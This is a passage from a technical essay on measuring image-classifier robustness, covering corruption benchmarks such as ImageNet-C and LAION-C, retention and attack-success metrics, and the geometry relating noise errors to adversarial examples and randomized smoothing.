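Relative scores also give a lot of weight to corruptions that add little to AlexNet's error, because that added error is the denominator. JPEG compression adds only 17 percentage points. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative score of 229% on JPEG compression, which accounts for almost half of the gap between its relative mCE of 117.9% and AlexNet's 100%.

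Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the relative scores that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. I think this depends too much on the decision to subtract corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy instead of dividing one by the other. Corruptions lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points from 56.5%, and ResNet-50's by about 37 points from 76.1%. Division shows clear progress, since AlexNet keeps 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 51%.

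### Retention

Retention, the ratio in that last comparison, is the score on perturbed inputs divided by the score on clean ones. It also has problems, as a medical example shows. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on seven sets of medical images, with only 50 training images per class. ZACH-ViT is a transformer that cuts the image into patches and does not use their positions. ABMIL combines information from the patches using learned weights.

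They tested five corruptions at three severities: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression, and cutting out part of the image. They also tested FGSM and ten-step PGD attacks at four budgets up to 8/255. Each rank below is a network's average over the seven datasets, where 1 is the best of the four networks.

| | ZACH-ViT | ABMIL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank, clean | 1.57 | 3.29 |
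| Mean rank, corruptions | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| Mean rank, PGD | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| Retention, corruptions | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Retention, FGSM | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Retention, PGD | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Under corruptions, ABMIL keeps more of its clean performance than ZACH-ViT but usually scores lower, and it starts from a weaker baseline on most of the datasets. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans with four classes, ABMIL's macro-F1 goes from 0.219 to 0.217, so it retains 99%, while ZACH-ViT's goes from 0.304 to 0.255, so it retains 84%. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes. Random guessing would score about 0.25 on this dataset. ABMIL retains nearly all of its score because that score was already no better than random guessing, and a network that ignored the image would retain 100%.

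Retention also depends on the scale of the score. For the two datasets with two classes, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero use AUC, the probability that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. ABMIL's clean AUC on breast scans is 0.706, so if a corruption reduced it to guessing, its retention would still be 0.71. A retention of 0.96 averaged over both kinds of score is hard to interpret on its own.

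Under PGD, ABMIL does better on both retention and mean rank. This is a poor reason to choose it, though, because the absolute scores are so low. Averaged over the seven datasets, ABMIL scores about 0.11 and ZACH-ViT about 0.10. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero caution that the differences between the best networks are often small and that they ran no significance tests. They conclude that ZACH-ViT has the better balance of clean and corrupted performance and ABMIL the better adversarial retention. That seems right, but neither network is robust to attack.

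### Counting failures the way ASR does

For accuracy under attack, retention is 1 minus ASR, because an image that was misclassified before the attack still counts as misclassified afterward. This relation need not hold for corruptions, because a network sometimes classifies a corrupted image correctly after misclassifying the clean one. For example, blur might remove a background detail that caused the error.

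Let $a$ be clean accuracy, $r$ the share of initially correct inputs that a corruption turns into errors, and $g$ the share of initially wrong inputs that it happens to put right. Then

$$\text{corruption accuracy} = a(1-r) + (1-a)g.$$

The counterpart of ASR is $r$. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly. After corruption, it still classifies 560 of those 800 correctly, along with 20 of the other 200. Corruption accuracy is 58% and retention is 58/80, or 72.5%, which suggests a failure rate of 27.5%. The actual failure rate among initially correct images is 240 out of 800, or 30%.

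So the tester needs to record which clean images the network classifies correctly, discard the corrupted copies of the others, and compute the error rate on the rest. Averaging this rate over the 75 conditions gives a number with the same denominator as ASR. The two measures still differ in other ways, such as that this number averages over corruptions while ASR aims at the worst case.

Papers usually report only the accuracies, but these still give a lower bound on $r$. The lucky corrections can only raise retention, so $r$ is at least 1 minus retention. On average, the corruptions therefore break at least 49% of the images that ResNet-50 initially classified correctly, and at least 63% of those that AlexNet did.

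*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies the term "attack success rate" (ASR) to images that no attacker made. One of its test sets is ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. These have no clean originals, so the paper approximates ASR from the fall in accuracy relative to ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. This approximation is sensible, but it can't track individual images. ImageNet-C doesn't need it because every corrupted image has a clean original.

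### The weights are part of the definition

Each formula averages over corruptions, so gains on some can cancel losses on others. Ford and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10-C, including an ordinary network and one trained on strong Gaussian noise. The noise-trained network was more accurate on the three noise corruptions (85% compared with 58%), but less accurate on fog (52% compared with 90%) and changed contrast (42% compared with 92%). Averaged over all corruptions, its accuracy was 74.7%, close to the ordinary network's 76.3%.

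Hendrycks and Dietterich saw a similar result when they ran images through a denoising program before classification. ResNet-50's mCE got worse, from 76.7% to 82.1%. They think the program slightly blurred images that had no noise, which wiped out the gains on noisy ones.

Changing the weights can even change which network scores best. The next table uses Ford and colleagues' accuracies for three CIFAR-10 networks. The third network was trained on weaker noise than the network above. The first column is their average over 15 corruptions, and the other two are averages over parts of the same results.

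| Training | All 15 | Without noise | Fog and contrast only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 81.8% | 74.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.2% | 79.4% | 65.2% |

Each column has a different winner. None of the three is the correct average in general. Someone choosing a network for a camera on a foggy coast should look at something like the last column, and someone with a cheap sensor in a dark warehouse should care much more about noise. (Even "all 15" needs a footnote here, since Ford and colleagues' average has speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.)

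Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula for corruption robustness weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the world. Their benchmark instead weights every corruption type equally, so frosted glass counts as much as fog, and it weights the five severities equally too. I don't see how they could have done better for a general benchmark, because the true frequencies depend on where the camera is. But as a result, corruption accuracy estimates accuracy on a mixture of images that probably no real camera produces.

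Researchers also change which corruptions and severities they include. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses five corruption types from CIFAR-10-C at severities 1, 3 and 5. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal features, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. It runs its detailed tests only on Gaussian and shot noise, the two of 19 corruptions that consistently lowered accuracy across networks. These choices are reasonable for their purpose, but the resulting accuracies cannot be compared with standard ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C scores.

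The choice of images matters in the same way. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds a test set for models that answer questions about pictures, and favours questions that corruption tends to affect, such as those about maps, charts and small text. This makes differences between models easier to see, but it also likely makes the failure rate higher than on ordinary questions.

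### The same noise in a different file

The definition also includes how the corrupted images are stored, though few people would think of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some JPEG damage. Ford and colleagues compared these files with images they corrupted in memory and gave directly to the network.

Their Inception v3 network, trained with Gaussian noise, had 57% accuracy on the most severe Gaussian noise when they applied the noise in memory, but 10% on the released files at the same severity. They attribute the whole drop to compression artifacts, although the difference between the two versions of an image is hard to see. A likely reason is that JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less exactly, and random noise is mostly fine detail. After compression, the noise looks the same to a person but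 differs from the noise the network trained on.

This also affects comparisons between networks. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network has 67.5% accuracy in memory and an ordinary one has 40.3%, a lead of 27 points. On the released files, the noise-trained network has 40.3% and the ordinary one 36.6%, a lead of less than 4 points. For the mildest change in contrast, the ordinary network leads in memory (68.2% to 66.5%), but the noise-trained one leads on the files (63.9% to 62.5%).

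CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because it was released as uncompressed arrays. For ImageNet-C, a paper has to state which version it used. Both versions are valid, since real cameras often produce JPEG files, but scores from the two don't belong in the same table.

### Fifteen corruptions as a sample

The benchmark's 3.75 million images are enough to estimate how a network handles the corruptions they contain, but for estimating how it would handle other kinds of damage, the sample size is closer to 15, the number of corruption types. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) make this argument in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They compare the corruptions in a benchmark to a test set and the distortions used in training to a training set, and point out that both sets are tiny.

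To see how much depends on the particular 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, they built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). They measured how each of 30 new corruptions shifts the internal features of a trained network and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, including a checkerboard of blanked-out squares, sparkles, and a pattern of concentric waves. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training has about the same error on both benchmarks, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one.

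Networks trained with special distortions did worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. Two of the training methods, AugMix and Patch Gaussian, have nearly equal errors on ImageNet-C (49.2% and 49.3%), but on ImageNet-C-bar their errors are 52.4% and 56.6%. Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training falls from almost nine points to about one, while AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as larger training sets or different architectures, and found no consistent drop. This suggests that the new corruptions aren't just harder in general.

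The result depends on which new corruptions are included. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues concede that this noise is similar in concept to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, and that their similarity measure may have failed when it rated the two as very different. They recommend setting aside some dissimilar corruptions for a final test. They think the four tuning corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose.

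Researchers also disagree about whether accuracy on simulated corruptions predicts accuracy on real ones, such as snow or blur. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) compared the two kinds and concluded that performance on ImageNet-C can track performance on real corruptions. Taori and colleagues reached a conflicting conclusion the same year. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right about their own data, if the simulated and real corruptions were similar in one study and dissimilar in the other. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their other results.

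### Networks that have seen it all before

ImageNet-C was designed for networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many current networks train on hundreds of millions of images collected from the web, including noisy, blurred, foggy and badly compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images that look like ImageNet-C's. A network trained on LAION-400M may therefore score highly on ImageNet-C because it saw similar corruptions in training, so a high score doesn't show that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

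Their replacement, LAION-C, has six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five levels of severity. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers cut from other images. The other four use glitches, bent vertical lines, overlapping geometric shapes, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The network only has to choose among 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat or chair.

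The scores are much more spread out than on ImageNet-C, where most of the modern networks that they tested stay close to or above 60% on average. On LAION-C, a ResNet-50 has 19.9% and the best network, from the EVA family, has 67.5%. In the laboratory, 19 people who saw each image for two and a half seconds averaged 47.0%, and the best of them reached 55.2%. (GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 and long since superseded, had 54.1%.)

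Among 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.66, which means that about one pair of networks in six is ranked in the opposite order on the second benchmark. Accuracy on ImageNet-C therefore predicts a good deal about performance on very strange images, but it isn't reliable for choosing between two strong networks.

These networks are less accurate on LAION-C, which is part of the evidence that it is less familiar to them. This isn't convincing by itself, because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying information. Li and colleagues therefore compared the image collections with a standard statistical distance and found LAION-C considerably further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 against 40). They also trained one network directly on the distortions, and its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%,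 so the images still contained enough information to classify them. Its accuracy on stickers only rose to 67.4%. Stickers cover about two-thirds of the object at the lowest level and over 90% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks that do well on them are using the background. Those correct answers would still count toward accuracy on corrupted inputs, although the networks may not have recognized the object.

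ImageNet-C can still separate good networks to some extent. *DINOv3* (2025) compares recent image encoders by training a simple classifier on top of each. Two of them, PEcore and SigLIP 2, have nearly the same clean accuracy, 89.3% and 89.1%, but their ImageNet-C scores are 22.7 and 30.0 (lower is better). The DINOv3 encoder has the best score, 19.6, despite a lower clean accuracy of 88.4%. If the benchmark were completely saturated, these scores would probably be much closer together.

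Researchers still use ImageNet-C in 2026, often together with newer sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests classifiers on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, a set of 12 corruptions that take the three-dimensional scene into account, and a corrupted version of a newer ImageNet test set. This seems sensible to me, because a network's familiarity with the corruptions is a problem only if the score is supposed to show how the network would handle damage that nobody thought to include. If we want to know how often it will be wrong in fog, it doesn't matter whether it learned about fog from the web.

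LAION-C will probably become less useful over time in the same way. Li and colleagues ask people not to train on it, but the dataset is public, and their own experiment shows how much training on the distortions can raise a network's score.

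## How are errors in random noise related to the nearest adversarial example?

Of the corruptions in the usual benchmarks, Gaussian noise has the simplest mathematical link to adversarial examples. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the noise level and the share of noisy copies of an input that a classifier gets wrong determine the distance from that input to the nearest error. Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so the accuracy of this calculation depends on how closely a flat boundary approximates the real one.

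Take a linear classifier and an image $x_0$ that it labels correctly. Its boundary is a plane, and its error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of that plane. Call the distance from $x_0$ to the plane $D$, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Movement parallel to the plane changes nothing, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier errs when that number is larger than $D$, which has probability

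$$\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

The four-pixel classifier used to illustrate FGSM has weights of -1, 2, -1 and 3 and gives its image a score of 0.5. The weight vector has length $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87, so the nearest error is at an L2 distance of 0.5/3.87 = 0.129. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.387 to the score, which makes it negative 9.8% of the time. The distance can also be computed from this error rate and $\sigma$, without the weights, as $-0.1 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.098) = 0.129$.

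In a larger example from Ford and colleagues, a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$ has its nearest error at distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = 0.23$. This distance is the same in any number of dimensions $n$, but the typical length of the noise, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, grows with $n$. It is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers. For the CIFAR-10 image, the nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

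### Where the length of the noise goes

Noise of length 5.54 is less severe than it sounds next to an attack of length 0.23, because nearly all of the noise is parallel to the boundary. It moves the image by about 0.1 in each of 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions, only one of which leads to the error. The attack moves the image by 0.23 in that direction alone.

A sphere shows the same effect. Noisy copies of an image lie close to the surface of a sphere around it, and the boundary cuts off a cap. In three dimensions, a plane that cuts off 1% of the surface lies at 98% of the radius from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions it lies at only 4.2% of the radius, because almost all of the surface is near the equator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the matching formula for noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions. A plane that cuts off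 a fraction $\rho$ of the ball lies about $(\varepsilon/\sqrt{d})\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$ from the centre. For a radius of 5.54 and a fraction of 1%, this distance is again 0.23.

Lowering the error rate in noise moves a flat boundary away only slowly:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

A linear classifier would have to err on fewer than three noisy copies in ten million to keep its nearest error beyond an L2 distance of 0.5, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues show that changes of L2 length below 5 are almost invisible on an ImageNet photograph. They calculate that ruling out errors within that distance would require an error rate below $10^{-15}$ even under very heavy noise ($\sigma = 0.6$), and such a rate is too low to check by sampling.

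The formula applies to one image at a time, while corruption accuracy is an average over a test set. An accuracy of 99% in noise could mean that every image fails 1% of the time. It could also mean that one image in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, in which case the average can't be used to estimate how far any of the others is from an error. Ford and colleagues examined this for a CIFAR-10 network they had trained and tested on noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand, so the errors were spread widely. If the boundary were flat, each of those images would have an error within 0.31.

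### How flat does the boundary have to be?

Before the work on corruption benchmarks, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied in *Robustness of classifiers* how far an input must move in a random direction before its label changes. For a linear classifier, they proved that this distance is of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the nearest error, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet images, that factor is about 400.

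They also studied a case between noise and attack, in which the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but only within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor becomes $\sqrt{d/m}$, so an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times longer than an unrestricted attacker does, which may still be invisible.

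For networks with curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues proved the same relation up to constant factors, provided the curvature is small enough. To measure curvature, they fit the largest possible ball against each side of the boundary at each point, then take one over the smallest radius. The maximum permitted curvature is proportional to $m/d$. For fully random noise on ImageNet, where $m = 1$, this radius must be at least 750,000 times the distance to the nearest error.

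This requirement is so strict because a slight bend in the boundary can greatly change the error rate in noise, even if it hardly matters to an attacker. Suppose noise carries a CIFAR-10 image 5.54 sideways and the boundary bends with a radius of 100 in every direction. At that distance, the boundary is about $5.54^2/(2 \times 100)$, or 0.15, away from its flat approximation. The boundary is only 0.23 from the original image.

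Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of all dimensions. They divided the measured distance by $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the nearest distance, so a perfect match would give 1. The averages lay between 1.00 and 1.10. The fit is close, but even the smallest ImageNet subspace had about 1,500 dimensions, so the experiment doesn't cover fully random noise, where the curvature condition is hardest to meet. For that case, they show two-dimensional pictures in which the boundary looks nearly straight except where the regions of two wrong labels meet.

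### Ford and colleagues' test

Ford and colleagues tested fully random noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with ordinary training or Gaussian augmentation, and on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. For each test image, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network errs on 1% of noisy copies. They then ran PGD from the clean image and recorded the L2 distance to the nearest error it found. If the decision boundary were flat, this distance would be $2.33\sigma$.

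Most of the plotted points lie near the predicted line. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from how often these networks fail in random noise, and that no strange property of the decision boundary is needed to explain them. This was a change of perspective, because many researchers had treated adversarial examples as a separate mystery.

The fit is looser than it may appear in the plot. Each point is the median of 50 images, which hides much of the scatter between images, and Ford and colleagues give no single number for the quality of the fit. They limited PGD to a distance of 1, so the comparison is uninformative for $\sigma$ above about 0.43. PGD also isn't guaranteed to find the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones.

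The adversarially trained network departs most from the line. Its nearest errors are further from the clean images than its error rate in noise would suggest, so an estimate of its adversarial robustness based on noise would be too low. A boundary that curves partway around the image would have this effect, because noise could reach it in many directions even though no part of it is close. The MNIST network that rounds its pixels doesn't fit the flat-boundary model at all.

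In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of decision boundaries directly. They searched for boundary points near CIFAR-10 images that their networks classified correctly, and computed the curvature at each point along every direction of the boundary. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Noise moves an image in all directions at once, so opposite bends partly cancel, which makes the flat approximation more accurate. The curvature was also much smaller in randomly chosen directions than in the directions that attacks use.

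They found that adversarial training moves the boundary away and flattens it. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier plot, in which the adversarially trained network fits the flat-boundary prediction worst. One possible explanation is that such a network tolerates stronger noise before its error rate reaches 1%, so its noisy images lie further out and the boundary would have to stay flat over a larger region. Small bends in the same direction could also add up over 3,072 dimensions. Or PGD may have overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example for a network trained to resist it. Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations, and the two papers used different networks.

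### A panda, a poodle and an indri

The best-known illustration of the flat picture is a two-dimensional slice through ImageNet's input space. Ford and colleagues took a photograph of a panda and added noise with $\sigma = 0.08$, which typically moves the image by 31. The network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From this rate, they predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246 from the photograph. A targeted attack, which aims at a chosen wrong label, found one at 0.189. In the slice, this error and one found by noise belong to the same region, whose edge is almost straight. The predicted distance was about 30% too high, which is impressively close given that the noisy images were typically 31 away.

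But an untargeted attack, which can use any wrong label, found an error at a distance of 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. The network classified that image as an indri, a kind of lemur. The error lies outside the slice.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how often the network classifies noisy images as indri, and Ford and colleagues report the rate only for poodles. If the indri region were a half-space at distance 0.024, noise of this strength would land in it 38% of the time. If the network did classify noisy images as indri that often, the formula would hold, and the only mistake would be applying it to the poodle instead of the indri. If it rarely did, the indri region near the panda would have to be a narrow wedge that an attack can find but noise almost never hits, and the assumption of a flat boundary would fail where an attacker would look.

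For the panda, 0.189 and 0.024 are both below the predicted 0.246, so in either case errors in noise correctly indicate an adversarial perturbation too small to see. This image doesn't establish the stronger claim, on which attack success rate depends, that adversarial examples are about as close as predicted from noise and no closer. At an L2 budget of 0.1, we would expect the attack to fail based on the poodle rate, but it succeeds.

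Other slices in the same paper are less clear, and in one of them the PGD error and the random error have different labels. A CIFAR-10 image in the appendix fits better. At $\sigma = 0.05$, about 1.7% of its noisy copies are errors, so the formula puts the boundary at a distance of 0.106, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the random errors for this image. Each error is about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average is only 0.33 away and is still misclassified. Averaging cancelled most of the noise that differed between the errors and left the part they share, which was enough to change the network's prediction.

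### A bound for noisy images

There is also a result that needs no assumption about the boundary. The classical isoperimetric inequality says that, of all plane figures with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that noise lands in a set. Suppose noise lands in the error set $E$ with probability $\mu$, and enlarge $E$ by including every point within $\varepsilon$ of it. The probability of landing in the enlarged set is then at least what it would be for a half-space:

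$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}\big[d(x, E) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of noisy copies of one image. At $\varepsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ the right-hand side is $\Phi(0)$, which is one half, so at least half of the noisy copies have an error within that distance. Ford and colleagues state the result in this form. If $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality when $E$ is a half-space. (If $\mu$ is one half or more, the median distance is zero, because at least half of the noisy copies are themselves errors.)

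If a classifier has a 1% error rate on noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of those copies are within a distance of 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% are within 0.4. This holds for any classifier.

This theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from *noisy* images, not from the clean image, although its expression is identical to the one for a linear classifier. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be right about every point within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong about every point beyond. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 5.54, give or take 0.07, so it crosses that boundary about 1% of the time. A typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one, which is 25 times as far as the linear formula predicts.

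Ford and colleagues tested five networks against the bound. For each test image they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median distance to the errors found. The medians were close to the upper limit, so these networks seem almost as robust around noisy images as any classifier with the same error rate in noise could be. Here too PGD can only overestimate a distance, so the networks may be further from the optimum than they look. The bound still means that a training method can make noisy images much safer from attack at a given $\sigma$ only by reducing errors in that noise.

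Other researchers have looked for a similar limit for clean images, which is much harder because nobody has a formula for how natural images are distributed. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) extends the Gaussian inequality to noise with unequal spread in different directions and to Lp norms with $p$ of 2 or more, as a step towards estimating the limit from data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the best robust training methods fall far short of the limit such estimates imply. It also argues that the usual limit is unrealistic because it doesn't account for labels. So this kind of geometry doesn't yet explain why networks are as vulnerable as they are on clean images.

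### Randomized smoothing

The same formula can also guarantee that no attack will succeed, if we change the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a "smoothed" classifier $g$ from any network $f$. To label an image, $g$ runs $f$ on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent label.

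Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent label in noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer of $g$ stays the same under every perturbation with L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If all the other answers are the same label, $p_B$ is $1 - p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.23, which is also the distance to the nearest error for a linear classifier with the same error rate in this noise.

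The two numbers agree because the linear classifier is the worst case. Suppose an attacker moves the image by $\delta$. The noise is now centred on a different point, and the most frequent label may become less frequent. Among all networks that give this label with probability $p_A$ around the original image, the one that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even for that network, the label keeps a probability of

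$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

With the numbers above, an attack of length 0.1 can reduce the label's share from 99% to no lower than 91%. The share could fall to 50%, costing the label its majority, only if the attack's length reached 0.23. Guaranteeing a larger radius would require knowing more about $f$ than these probabilities.

The guarantee applies only to $g$. The original network $f$ may still have an adversarial example at distance 0.01, if the region of errors around it is so small that noise rarely lands there. Smoothing leaves this error in $f$, but the error doesn't change the prediction of $g$, which is the class that $f$ outputs most often under noise. For a linear $f$ with two classes, $f$ and $g$ are the same classifier, and the certified radius is the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. For a deep network, accuracy in noise alone doesn't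 guarantee any minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example of $f$.

In practice one has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first drew 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. The finite number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is slightly under 1, so the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8 times $\sigma$.

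These were their best ImageNet results, from a sample of 500 images:

| L2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. The base network has to classify noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with Gaussian augmentation. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise on an ImageNet image has a length of about 97, almost 200 times the radius in the first row. They point out that larger images help, because a high-resolution image remains recognizable under noise that would make a small one unrecognizable.

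### A dispute about dimension

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found that random noise rarely causes errors even on images that are vulnerable to adversarial attack. They took images that a gradient attack could break and applied 2,000 random perturbations to each, up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the attack broke 94.2% of the images. Of those, only 2.5% were misclassified under any of the 2,000 random perturbations.

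They also prove a bound for a flat boundary at distance $\varepsilon$. If perturbations come evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ in $n$ dimensions, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For perturbations ten times the length of the nearest error, this is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and effectively zero for ImageNet. They conclude that the number of random noise samples needed to find adversarial vulnerability grows exponentially with the dimension, and they extend this criticism to randomized smoothing.

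This result is compatible with Ford and colleagues' claim that failures in noise reveal nearby errors. Both results use the same geometry but hold different quantities fixed. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise, so each pixel gets less of it as images get larger. Ford and colleagues fix $\sigma$, the noise per pixel, so the total length grows as $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. With $\delta = \sigma\sqrt{n}$, the bound levels off at about $\frac{1}{2}e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, which does not depend on the dimension. For $\varepsilon = 0.23$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is 3% and the exact rate is 1%.

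Random noise must have a much larger norm than the adversarial perturbation before it reveals errors, and for ImageNet ten times the norm is far from enough. The criticism of smoothing is weaker because smoothing only has to estimate which label the network predicts most often under noise, rather than find the original network's rare errors. Cohen and colleagues did this with the same number of samples, 100,000, for small and large images.

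Sutton and colleagues' measurements can also be used to check whether the decision boundary is flat, although they don't use them this way. If the boundary were flat and at the distance their attack found, 2,000 random perturbations of ten times that length should almost never break an ImageNet image, meaning that at least one of them causes an error. They broke 2.5% of the images. On CIFAR-10, where the networks had only two classes to choose from, they typically broke 41%, compared with about 0.02% predicted for a flat boundary. One explanation is that the attack overestimated the distances. For the perturbations to have an even chance of breaking an image with a flat boundary, the nearest error would have to be about 1.6 times closer than the attack found on CIFAR-10, and about 11 times closer on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 overestimate is quite plausible, because they recorded the smallest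 harmful step along only one direction per image. An overestimate as large as the ImageNet one is less plausible, so the boundary may well be bent for those few ImageNet images.

### Gaussian noise and L2 distance only

All of these results depend on the symmetry of Gaussian noise, which has the same spread in every direction of input space, making L2 the natural distance. A certified L2 radius can be converted to L-infinity, but the resulting guarantee is very weak. On a full-size ImageNet image, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an attack that changes every pixel value by 0.33/255, about a twelfth of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes by smoothing with other kinds of noise, and also mentions negative results on smoothing.

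The formula applies even less well to fog and changed contrast. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the average by a fixed rule, so a given image and severity have only one outcome, and there is no error rate to put into the formula. Simulated fog is random, but it brightens large connected areas together, so it moves the image a long way in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Even the extended inequality in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* applies only to Gaussian disturbances. A network could therefore have a large certified radius after smoothing and still fail in light fog, because fog can move the image well outside the certified ball in a direction where the noise moves it very little.

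## Does the gap come from the kind of perturbation or from taking the worst case?

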